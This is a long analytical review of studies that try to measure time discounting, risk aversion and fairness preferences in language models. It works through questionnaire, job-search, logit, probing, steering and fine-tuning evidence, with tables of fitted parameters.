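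Changing the labels had little effect on most models. Changing the framing shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and left others almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment more often when it was larger, taking $100,000 in ten years 62.5 percent of the time and the two larger sums every time.

Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score also wrongly predicted its choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years. With a k of 0.0025, the $20,000 is worth about $13,700 today and the $100,000 about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. With no time horizon, it chose the $100,000 in 97 percent of cases. However, the questionnaire used very different prompts and sums, and people also discount large sums less steeply.

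The time horizons are closer to a test of comprehension than of patience. If the horizon is one, two or five years, the ten-year option pays out too late, so the six-month option is correct however patient the model is. The leading closed models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the six-month option 95 to 100 percent of the time. With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 82 percent of the time. The 2507 version of that model chose the ten-year option about half the time because it almost always picked whichever option came first.

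Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by using a cutoff at ten years, without working out which option would pay in time. The test can't establish this for Opus 4.7, because the later option always paid at exactly ten years and a model that calculated correctly would have the same cutoff. The evidence is better for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose answers again depended on the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. Moving the later payment to, say, seven years would distinguish a fixed cutoff from a calculation.

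### Delay with the wrong sign

A discount rate makes sense only if a longer wait requires more compensation. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models meet this condition by varying the delay and the extra payment separately. They offered sums of up to $85 over delays of up to 180 days, and told the models to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. They estimated how the probability of choosing the later sum changed with the delay and with the extra payment.

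Even with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer waits, so the estimated effect of delay had the wrong sign and a fitted discount rate k would be meaningless. Most of the other models, including several reasoning models, also failed to show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer waits with or without reasoning, although the amounts differed between the two modes.

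The 27-question form is a weak test of whether a model discounts at all. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off, 24 of the 27 answers agreed with a single discount rate, k. But the form pairs long delays with small premiums, so a model can get a result like this by considering only the premium.

A more basic check is whether a model becomes more patient when told to. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The models then saw eight choices between sums of up to about 20 cents, paid a few weeks apart, and had to give the number of the first question in which they would wait for the later payment. The possible answers corresponded to discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95.

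Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to covering that whole range. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt. The answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare these two models to random number generators.

The answer format may explain some of these failures. The prompt asked for only a single number, so most of the models could not work through the eight choices before answering. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini are reasoning models, so they could. Their success shows that they understood the instruction and the task, but it does not show how patient they are without an instruction. They also chose patiently when told to act as an AI agent, and less patiently when told they were living through a national disaster.

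### Interest rates, risk and inflation

Even consistent choices between sums of money might not measure impatience. Suppose someone can borrow at 20 percent a year and has to choose between $100 today and $130 in a year. They can choose the $130, borrow $100 to spend now, repay $120 and keep $10. This is the better choice however impatient they are, because borrowing lets them spend money before they receive it. If they do this arithmetic, the smallest later payment they would wait for depends on their borrowing rate, not their patience.

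Economists raise the same objection to human studies, although many subjects don't do the arithmetic. With human subjects, an experimenter can avoid the problem by offering something nobody can borrow or save, such as tedious work to do this week or next. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model.

A language model has no bank account and doesn't spend the money, so any interest rate it uses has to come from the prompt or from its own assumptions. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the rational discount rate depends on interest rates, but their prompt doesn't give one. An assumed savings rate can't explain all of the models' impatience, however. A model that scores 0.0016 on the questionnaire typically chooses $54 now over $60 in 111 days, even though waiting would return about 37 percent a year, far more than an ordinary savings account pays.

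Another possible explanation is doubt that the later payment will arrive. Suppose a model is completely patient but assumes that 14 percent of promised payments never arrive, however long the delay. It would wait only if the later sum were at least 16 percent larger. On the 27-question form, it would score 0.0016.

Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's written reasoning into topics and found several of these considerations in it, namely risk, other uses for the money and urgent needs. Risk came up more often as the delay grew. Other investments came up less often as the offered interest rate rose, as one would expect if GPT-4 were comparing the offer with returns available elsewhere.

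Stated reasons can be misleading, though. Qwen3-4B mentioned possible inflation when it chose $31 today over $85 in a week. It then chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which inflation would justify only if prices rose twentyfold in that week. The model was probably repeating a familiar phrase about money without estimating anything.

Experimenters could test these explanations by stating in the prompt that both payments are certain, prices won't change and savings earn 5 percent a year. A model that calculates present values should then be indifferent between about $95 today and $100 in a year. If the stated rate is 20 percent instead, the switching point should fall to about $83. A model that switched at $63 in both cases would not be using the stated interest rate, but its choices could still reflect a fixed habit rather than impatience.

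## A discount factor inferred from job search, and the claim that it is stable

Someone who turns down a job offer gives up pay now for the chance of a better offer later, so the offers people accept can reveal how patient they are. Cook and colleagues had their eight smaller models decide whether to accept job offers, and calculated a discount factor, δ, from the answers. They write in their introduction that they "document stable discounting patterns under tightly controlled prompts".

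Their abstract describes the models' preferences in this experiment as "more fragile" than in the dictator game. In the abstract of an earlier version, Cook (2025) wrote that the answers "in some cases suggest inconsistent preferences". Whether the discounting is stable depends on what has to stay the same, and its stability matters only if δ measures patience.

### The reservation wage

The experiment uses a model of job search that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit, b, and a random wage offer. If they accept, they earn that wage every day from then on. If they refuse, they lose the offer and receive another the next day. The worker knows the distribution that offers are drawn from.

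The best policy is to accept any offer above a fixed threshold, called the reservation wage. Border (2000), in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, derives the equation for this threshold, w:

w − b = δ/(1 − δ) × h(w)

The left side is the cost of searching for one more day, which is the wage the worker gives up minus the benefit. On the right, h(w) is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds w, counting lower offers as zero. An extra dollar a day starting tomorrow is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). The worker is indifferent when the cost equals the expected gain.

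A worker's threshold is higher if the worker is more patient, receives a higher benefit, or faces more variable offers. QuantEcon's *Job Search I* explains that variability is attractive because the worker can take the high offers and refuse the low ones.

Cook and colleagues also include a chance that the worker dies on any given day. This has the same effect as impatience, because future pay is worth less if the worker may not live to receive it. A worker who doesn't discount at all but has a 1 percent daily chance of dying has an effective δ of 0.99, meaning that they behave like an immortal worker with that δ.

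If the benefit and the distribution of offers are known, every threshold above the benefit corresponds to exactly one effective δ between 0 and 1. This is an improvement on the dictator game, where many sets of parameters fit equally well, and on data from real markets, where researchers have to infer payoffs as well as patience. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that people's choices may fit several discount factors even when something changes only their future payoffs. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) reports that empirical researchers rarely estimate the discount factor in such models.

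But calculating δ this way assumes that the searcher accepts the stated payoffs, is neutral about risk and finds the best threshold. We can't test those assumptions with a single threshold, since any threshold above the benefit fits some δ.

### From yes-or-no answers to a threshold

The basic prompt tells the model that it is an unemployed worker and gives the benefit, the mean and standard deviation of the offers, the chance of dying each day and the current offer. The model answers only "yes" or "no". Cook and colleagues asked about a range of current offers while holding everything else fixed, and they call each such set of questions an experiment. They then looked for the wage at which the model switched from refusing to accepting.

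Because models sometimes gave a stray "yes" below the apparent threshold or a stray "no" above it, the researchers allowed for errors. They fitted one probability of acceptance below a switching point and another above it, and required three things before treating the switching point as a reservation wage:

1. The two probabilities had to describe the answers better than a single one, after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters.
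2. The model had to be more likely to accept above the switching point than below it.
3. The error rate had to be under 50 percent on each side.

The third condition makes the second redundant. It is also lenient, since a model could accept 40 percent of the offers it should refuse and still pass. Cook and colleagues say they chose this condition largely as a matter of taste.

Among the larger models, Gemma 3 had a valid threshold nearly every time, the two Mistral Small models were close behind, and Phi 4 also did well. In the job-search version, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 switched from refusing offers to accepting them with few stray answers. This consistency is the experiment's best evidence for stability. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer, and the reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the basic one.

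Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. Impatience can't explain this, because the worker would earn less that day and every day afterwards.

The average δ was generally between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. In the job search a period is one day, so even a δ of 0.8 means that $100 in a week is worth $21 now. The discount rates that other models showed on the money questionnaire imply that a day's delay reduces the value of a payment by only about 0.2 percent. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't match the usual human estimates.

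They had expected models to be impatient because users prefer assistants that answer directly, without many follow-up questions. But answering quickly is different from caring less about next week's wages.

### Many runs yield no discount factor

Even a valid threshold doesn't always yield a δ. The number of experiments that Cook and colleagues used in their regressions falls sharply between the analysis of thresholds and the analysis of discount factors:

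| Model | With a valid threshold | With a δ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 71% |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 68% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 43% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 82% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Not estimated | – |

Most of OLMo 2's thresholds were kept, but it had few to begin with. If every model took part in at least 1,080 experiments, at most 17 percent of OLMo 2's experiments and at most 30 percent of Phi 4 Reasoning's produced a δ.

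Cook and colleagues say that a missing δ often means the threshold was below the benefit. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the mean of $200. Its threshold yields a δ if the benefit is $100. But if the benefit is $220, the model accepts some jobs that pay less than the benefit, and the experiment is dropped from the analysis because it has no δ. The average δ therefore excludes the cases in which the model's rule is most obviously wrong.

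The remaining estimates still vary a lot. For almost every model, the standard deviation of δ under a single wording was between 0.2 and 0.3. If δ were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, its standard deviation would be 0.29.

### A rule of thumb that looks like impatience

The prompt tells the model to maximize lifetime income. A model that followed this instruction would treat a dollar next month like a dollar today, apart from the chance of dying before receiving it. The experiment therefore doesn't leave the model free to decide how patient to be. A low δ shows that the model's answers fall short of the stated goal, possibly because the best threshold is hard to calculate.

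Suppose the benefit is $100, offers follow a normal distribution with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50, and the model accepts any offer above the mean. The next offer exceeds this $200 threshold half the time, by about $40 on average, so h(w) is about $20. Another day of searching costs $100. The equation balances when δ/(1 − δ) is about 5, which gives an effective δ of 0.83.

If the daily chance of dying is 1 percent, the effective δ should be 0.99 and the best threshold is about $271. An offer that high arrives only about once in 13 days. Waiting for it gives an expected lifetime income of about $27,300. Accepting anything above the mean gives $23,900, about 13 percent less, but requires almost no calculation. If a model used this simpler rule, its fitted δ would be so low that it would imply $100 in a week was worth only $28.

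A model might also arrive at this rule by not planning far enough ahead. Suppose it doesn't discount at all but compares the current offer only with collecting the benefit today and accepting whatever comes tomorrow. With a 1 percent chance of dying, its threshold is 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × $200, or $199. If it considers two more offers instead of one, the threshold rises to about $218 and the fitted δ rises from 0.83 to 0.91. For a similar reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* treats limited planning and discounting as separate parts of its model of choice.

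People also tend to stop searching too early. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks* (Schunk and Winter, 2007) considers both risk attitudes and rules of thumb as explanations. Risk aversion lowers the reservation wage, so a researcher who assumed the searcher was risk-neutral would mistake it for impatience too.

Houser and Winter (2002), in *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?*, tested how much the estimated discount factor depends on the search rule people are assumed to follow. They had 68 students search for a low price on an item, paying a small fee for each new quote. Some sellers delivered immediately and others after 14 days, and students received their earnings on delivery. The average two-week discount factor was 0.65 assuming everyone searched optimally and 0.70 allowing for rules of thumb, a difference that wasn't statistically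 significant.

However, the estimates for individual students often changed substantially. Only the estimates that allowed for rules of thumb correlated with the students' scores on a personality survey about how much they considered the future. A single language model is more like one of those students than the whole group, so the reassuring result for the average doesn't apply to it.

### What changes the threshold

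Changing the conditions of the search can help separate impatience from a rule of thumb. The table gives the thresholds of four hypothetical searchers. The first column uses the conditions of the example above, and each of the other columns changes one of them.

| Searcher | Original threshold | Standard deviation $75 | 10% chance of dying | Benefit $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises lifetime income | $271 | $313 | $216 | $278 |
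| Discounts, δ = 0.84 | $200 | $215 | $186 | $216 |
| Discounts, δ = 0.50 | $152 | $156 | $147 | $181 |
| Accepts anything above the mean | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |

A searcher who maximises lifetime income should respond strongly to both the spread of offers and the chance of dying. Someone with a δ of 0.5 hardly responds to either, because they give little weight to anything beyond the next few days. Changing the benefit is more useful for telling a steep discounter from someone who accepts anything above the mean. When the benefit rises by $50, the discounter's threshold rises by $29, while the other searcher's doesn't change.

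Cook and colleagues regressed the models' thresholds on these conditions. The variables appear to be standardised, so each figure below is the change in the threshold when a condition increases by one standard deviation.

| Model | Benefit | Mean offer | Spread of offers | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 32.8 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
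| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.2 | 26.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 16.5 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Phi 4 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 4.2 | 47.2 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 3.8 | 48.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

No model clearly lowered its threshold when the search was more likely to end, and OLMo 2 raised it. Only Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 clearly raised their thresholds when offers were more spread out, while Mistral v0.3, which isn't in the table, lowered its threshold. Most of the models therefore don't seem to have worked out the best policy. The paper doesn't state how much the researchers varied the chance of ending or the spread of offers, so some of these effects may be small because the changes were small.

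People also underreact to these conditions, though less completely. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, had 69 students decide when to invest in a project that fluctuated in value and could expire at any moment. In one version, the best policy was to wait until the project was worth 80 percent more than it cost, but the students invested at about 60 percent on average. They responded too little to volatility and the chance of expiry. Over 80 rounds they learned to wait longer. A language model can't learn across rounds like this if each question starts a new conversation.

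The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 came closest to accepting any offer above the mean. Their thresholds rose with the mean offer but hardly changed with the benefit. Steep discounting can hardly explain this, since a searcher's threshold should follow the benefit more closely when δ is lower.

That comparison assumes that the benefit and the mean varied by similar amounts, and the table suggests they did. If both rise by a dollar, any sensible threshold should also rise by a dollar. The two effects add up to between 51 and 57 for every model in the table, though the models divide that total very differently. Such similar totals would be a surprising coincidence if either the benefit or the mean had varied much more than the other.

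The fitted discount factors also mostly changed as the rule would predict. If a model keeps its threshold at $200 while the benefit rises from $100 to $150, its fitted δ falls from 0.83 to 0.71. In the regressions for all three Phi 4 models and Mistral Small 3.2, a higher benefit went with a lower δ, and a higher mean offer with a higher δ. The rule also predicts a lower δ when offers are more spread out, but no model clearly showed that.

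Gemma 3 and the Mistral Small models don't fit the rule, because their thresholds responded about equally to the benefit and the mean. They may have been discounting steeply, or accepting any offer above the midpoint of the two.

In the original example, the halfway rule gives a threshold of $150 and a δ of 0.48. If the standard deviation is $25 or $75 instead of $50, δ is 0.50 or 0.45. If the benefit is $150, δ is 0.42. A model's fitted δ could therefore be fairly stable even if time played no part in its choices.

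### Stable in what respect?

The simplest kind of stability is giving the same answer when asked the same question again. The larger models' clean thresholds suggest that they were fairly consistent in this sense. But Cook and colleagues don't report how much δ varied when they repeated an experiment with the same wording and conditions. Their standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 also include the effect of changing the benefit, the offers and the chance of ending.

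Some of that variation may come from imprecise measurement. If the benefit is $180 and the mean offer is $200, moving the threshold from $190 to $200 raises δ from 0.28 to 0.50. One or two stray answers could move the threshold that far.

This experiment doesn't test whether the discount factor stays stable when the order of the options changes, although order largely decided the answers of some of the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. The prompt always uses "yes" for accepting an offer and "no" for refusing it, so a model that tends to say yes would accept too many offers and look impatient. The experiment could have checked for this by asking whether the model wanted to keep searching, so that "yes" meant refusing the offer.

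Stability across payoffs would make δ a "deep" parameter. Gemma 3's δ was the most stable. It didn't clearly change with the benefit, the mean offer, the spread or the chance of ending, except that it was 0.26 lower in experiments where the benefit exceeded the mean offer. Mistral Small 3.1's δ was nearly as stable, and was 0.10 lower in those experiments. In the other five models, δ changed with the mean offer, and in four of them it also changed with the benefit.

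For most models, δ also didn't vary with the chance of ending. This isn't necessarily a good sign, because if the reported δ is the effective one, it should fall as that chance rises. Cook and colleagues don't make clear whether they removed the chance of ending before reporting δ.

The paper tests stability across wordings with two prompt masks. These were meant to discourage models from recognising the job-search problem, as many had done immediately in earlier tests. In one, the model owns a good and receives offers for it. In the other, it owns a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. The table gives the δ that the paper's regression predicts for each wording, with average economic conditions and a benefit no higher than the mean offer.

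| Model | Job search | Selling a good | Selling a financial asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | – | 0.96 |
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Changing the scenario from selling a financial asset to looking for a job raised δ by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.52 for OLMo 2. Mistral Small 3.1 went from the least patient model to the second most patient.

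Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search wording may affect the results because models already know the McCall problem. This knowledge would make most models look more patient than they are, but make OLMo 2 and Phi 4 look less patient. Cook and colleagues allow for other interpretations, and another explanation seems likely for Phi 4. A model that remembered the solution and applied it to the stated goal would hold out for good offers, but Phi 4's δ in the job search was only 0.20.

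As in the dictator game, the masks change other things too. The prompt about selling a good calls the benefit a "reserve price", which normally means the lowest price a seller will take. A model that took the phrase literally would accept almost anything above the benefit, so its inferred δ would be close to zero. That prompt also gives the mean and standard deviation only for offers in previous rounds, so the model has to assume future offers will be similar.

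Personas explained only about 1 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's job-search results, compared with 65 percent in its dictator-game results. For the other models, they explained no more than about 6 percent of the variation in job search. Cook and colleagues had expected the descriptions to convey different levels of patience and risk tolerance. But if the prompt still told each character to maximize lifetime income, a cautious accountant and an adventurous student should have used the same threshold. Personas may therefore have had little effect because the models followed that instruction, not because they had a firm preference of their own.

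Cook and colleagues claim only that δ is stable under "tightly controlled prompts", by which they may mean prompts with fixed wording. Stability under fixed wording is a reasonable description of the larger models' thresholds, which the regressions predict well. It doesn't fit the discount factors, which have standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 even for one model under one wording.

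## What internal scores, steering and fine-tuning show

Researchers often can't tell from a language model's choices alone whether it has a preference or just a habit of answering a certain way. In principle, they could tell by examining and altering the model's internal workings. They can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, change them partway through and see whether the answer changes. They can also retrain the model towards a preference they choose.

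### A score for every possible answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

Pr(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the only plausible answers are A, with a score of 2, and B, with a score of 3. At temperature 1, the model answers B with probability e³/(e² + e³), or 73 percent. The probability is 62 percent at temperature 2 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5.

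Cook and colleagues assumed this formula for offers in the dictator game. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the match is exact when the answer is a single token. The score takes the place of utility, and the temperature sets the size of the Gumbel noise. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from choices.

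However, the equivalence alone doesn't make the scores a utility, because it holds for every prompt. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" scores far higher than "Lyon", but that isn't a preference for Paris. The scores behave like a utility only if one fixed function of the payoffs explains them across many different choices. Buchanan and Foster accept this condition and test whether the scores meet it.

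Reading the scores wouldn't solve the problem with the dictator-game estimates either. It would give the exact probability of each single-token offer, but many sets of parameters would still fit those probabilities equally well.

### Twelve models choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster studied risk, not sharing or waiting. Each prompt offered two investments, for example A with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and B with 12 and 20 percent. The model had to answer with one letter. They assumed that the value of an investment is

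V = μ − ρ(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and ρ measures risk aversion. The difference between the two scores should then equal a constant, c, times the difference in V. Return and risk varied separately across the prompts, so the data determine both c and ρ.

In the example, B leads by an estimated 3.2 units of V for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1 for Google's Gemma 4. But c is 0.039 for Llama and 1.48 for Gemma 4. Without any bias towards one position, Llama would choose B about 53 percent of the time and Gemma 4 more than 99.9 percent of the time. The two models rank the investments the same way, but the ranking affects Gemma 4's answers far more strongly.

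The twelve models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of them reasoned before answering. For the five closed models, the researchers had to estimate most of the probabilities from repeated answers. Every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven of the models also preferred A to C at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86 percent of the time. All twelve were risk-averse. The softmax formula does not guarantee any of these results, so they are evidence of consistency about risk and return.

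The strength of preference was much less stable. When A and B described the same investment, nine of the twelve models gave one of the letters more than 95 percent of the probability on average. The same bias also affected choices between different investments. Buchanan and Foster swapped the order of the options for the seven open-weight models. The models chose the same position both times in 14 percent of pairs when one investment offered a higher return at higher risk, and in 42 percent when the two were about equally attractive.

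Asking in both orders can remove this bias. Suppose answer A scores 3 higher than answer B, then 1 lower than B after the two investments swap places. The investments then account for a gap of 2 and the position for a gap of 1. Researchers need to do this for every pair because the bias varies. Qwen3-8B favoured the first position on average in one set of pairs and the second in another.

Adding a third option also changed how the models chose between the first two, A and B, even when it was worse than both. The scores of A and B changed when the third option was added to the prompt. If they had stayed the same, so would the odds of A against B, because in the softmax formula those odds depend only on the two scores. Gemma 4's result corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a change of about 17 percent. Llama may look better mainly because its scores are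 so close together. When the researchers trained versions of it with scores up to four times as far apart, the version with the widest gaps did far worse on this test.

These shifts are a serious problem for parameters fitted to how often a model chooses each option, including the dictator-game estimates of guilt above 0.5. They matter less for identifying which option a model ranks first.

The scores are also sensitive to wording. Llama 3.1 8B had a risk aversion of 0.0091 with the original prompt and 0.00015 when the same figures appeared in a more compact layout. With the first value, it would prefer a 5 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 percent to an 8 percent return with a standard deviation of 25 percent, but with the second it would prefer the riskier investment. Its estimate changed 60-fold, while the twelve models' estimates under the original wording differed by less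 than a factor of four. Gemma 4's estimate barely changed with the new wording.

### Where one model processes time

The scores are the last step of the computation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked at earlier steps in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that chose the ten-year payment almost regardless of order when the prompt set no deadline. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0, and each one updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt.

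The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish short-term answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", from long-term ones, such as "Culture-building and capability development". Its accuracy was about 80 percent at layer 0, over 95 percent from around layer 17 and 99.2 percent at layer 26. This shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it. The high accuracy at layer 0 suggests that much of the difference is in the vocabulary.

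Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. The largest effects came from attention components, which carry information between tokens, in layers 21 and 24, and from other components in layers 31 and 35. Together, the methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, from 17 to 35.

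Patching is better evidence of a mechanism than any pattern of choices, because the researchers changed part of the computation and the answer changed as a result. It is less clear what that part represents. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a time horizon and told the model to choose the best option for it, so a component that matters there may represent the stated horizon rather than the model's own patience. The layer-24 attention component also mattered when the model only had to classify a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term.

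The location is also not very specific. Layers 17 to 35 make up more than half of the model, and in much of that range Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which is unrelated to time. They have good evidence about where Qwen processes time horizons, but much less about where, or whether, it stores a preference between them.

They then used the probe to make a steering vector, which they added to the model's activations as it answered. The strongest setting they recommend, at layer 22, raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 77 percent. Subtracting the vector made short-term answers more likely. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate.

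In open-ended answers, adding the vector also made the model write more about strategy, and subtracting it made the model write more about dealing with urgent problems. The examples used to build the vector contrasted management styles and included no sums of money or delays, so the vector may have changed the topic or the tone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that it "may capture correlated features rather than purely temporal preference".

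A more direct test would apply the vector while the model chose between sums of money. If the vector affects patience, it should change how much extra the model requires to wait, but not its choice between two sums paid on the same day. If the model also started taking the smaller of two same-day payments, the vector would be affecting something other than patience.

### Steering offers and job searches

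Cook and colleagues made their steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. In one pair, one prompt described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent", and both then described the currency trade. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gives a direction that represents the difference between the two instructions. The researchers added multiples of this direction to the model's activations while it played the ordinary dictator game in the first person.

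Steering towards "rational" generally moved offers towards zero, and steering towards "fair" moved them towards half. Gemma 3, which otherwise always offered nothing, also made more equal offers at extreme steering strengths. The vector came from a prompt about currency but worked in a game about dividing a pot, so it must represent something more general than the wording of the trade.

Adding the steering vector may do much the same as telling the model to be fair, and a model can follow such an instruction whatever produced its original offers. The word "rational" also suggests careful calculation as well as selfishness. If a model had missed the refusal rule and steering made it work through that rule, its offers would fall without any change in how it valued fairness.

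Multiplying gifts would also help test what a "fair" vector does. If the recipient gets four times the amount given, both players end up with the same amount when the gift is 20 percent of the pot. A vector that increases aversion to inequality should therefore move gifts towards 20 percent, while one that only makes the answer "half" more likely should move them towards 50 percent.

Patience was harder to steer. In the job-search task, the daily chance of dying makes waiting risky as well as slow, so Cook and colleagues made one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance. The risk vector moved Phi 4's fitted discount factor, δ, across a wide range, up to about 0.85. Gemma 3's δ didn't respond at any steering strength. Neither vector was clearly more effective, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models treated the problem as one of patience or risk.

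Phi 4's response to steering doesn't show that its δ measures patience, because a stronger tendency to answer "no" would also raise δ. Gemma 3's lack of response could reflect a firm preference, a fixed rule or a poor steering vector. Cook and colleagues suspect that some models represent preferences too diffusely for a single vector to capture.

### Training a preference into a model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Buchanan and Foster used it to give Llama 3.1 8B a specific level of risk aversion. For each pair of investments, they calculated how far apart the two scores should be for a chooser with that level of risk aversion, then adjusted the model to bring its scores closer to that difference. The training also penalised position bias and sensitivity to a third option.

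With a target of 0.0001, the trained model's estimated risk aversion on new pairs was 0.000087. With a target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. (The researchers say that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but their own standard errors put both outside. The misses are too small to matter in practice.)

This is a useful check on the method because it recovers a utility function that the researchers put there, but it doesn't show that the original Llama had one. The new pairs also came from the same task as the training pairs, so the trained model may have learned to score two investments without acquiring an attitude to risk that would affect, say, a choice of insurance.

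Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on one game and tested it on others. They trained two versions, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The first was trained to maximise its own payoff, and the second, "moral" version to give equal weight to its expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. They call the latter part Kantian, after the idea of acting as one would want everyone to act.

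They then fitted envy, guilt and the Kantian weight to each version's choices in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games.

| Model | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version, fitted | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version, target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moral version, fitted | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

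Training changed the parameters a lot, but they only partly reached their targets. The self-interested version's Kantian weight moved in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as summaries of behaviour, not as the model's true internal preferences.

The self-interested version's choices suggest that it had partly learned an answer pattern. It cooperated as first mover in every prisoner's dilemma and never cooperated as second mover, whatever the payoffs. It cooperated first even in one game where, by its own stated beliefs, defecting would earn about 50 points on average and cooperating about 28. The researchers suggest that it did this because cooperating was the best first move in many of the training examples.

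The fine-tuned GPT-4o also mistakenly refused the lowest offer in the ultimatum game every time. Accepting earned 15 points and refusing earned 10, so a self-interested responder should accept. Before training, GPT-4o accepted that offer 54 percent of the time.

Training on a few hundred examples about a simple game can alter much more than the parameter it targets. Lu and colleagues report that their trained models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better and did better on a test of social bias, though neither improvement is a change in how a model values payoffs.

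The moral version's pricing is hard to explain by the formula it learned from. When two versions of a model competed on price and the prompt encouraged competition, the moral version charged well below the level expected of self-interested competitors. But its formula counts only its own profit, and considering what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should lead it to charge more, because both sellers earn more when both prices are higher. The training may have taught the model to be moral in the everyday sense of not overcharging.

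## Do measured preferences predict behaviour in other games?

If a fitted parameter describes what a language model values, it should help predict the model's choices in a different game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three models standard preference tasks and three cooperation games, then fitted the same utility function to both. The models seemed to value another player's money about as much as their own in the tasks, but hardly at all in the games.

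### Fifteen tasks and three games

The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. The fifteen tasks, or elicitation instruments, contain 220 choices in all. In six of the tasks, the model divides money between itself and a recipient who has no say. In the other nine, it weighs money against an environmental benefit, such as a donation to an environmental charity.

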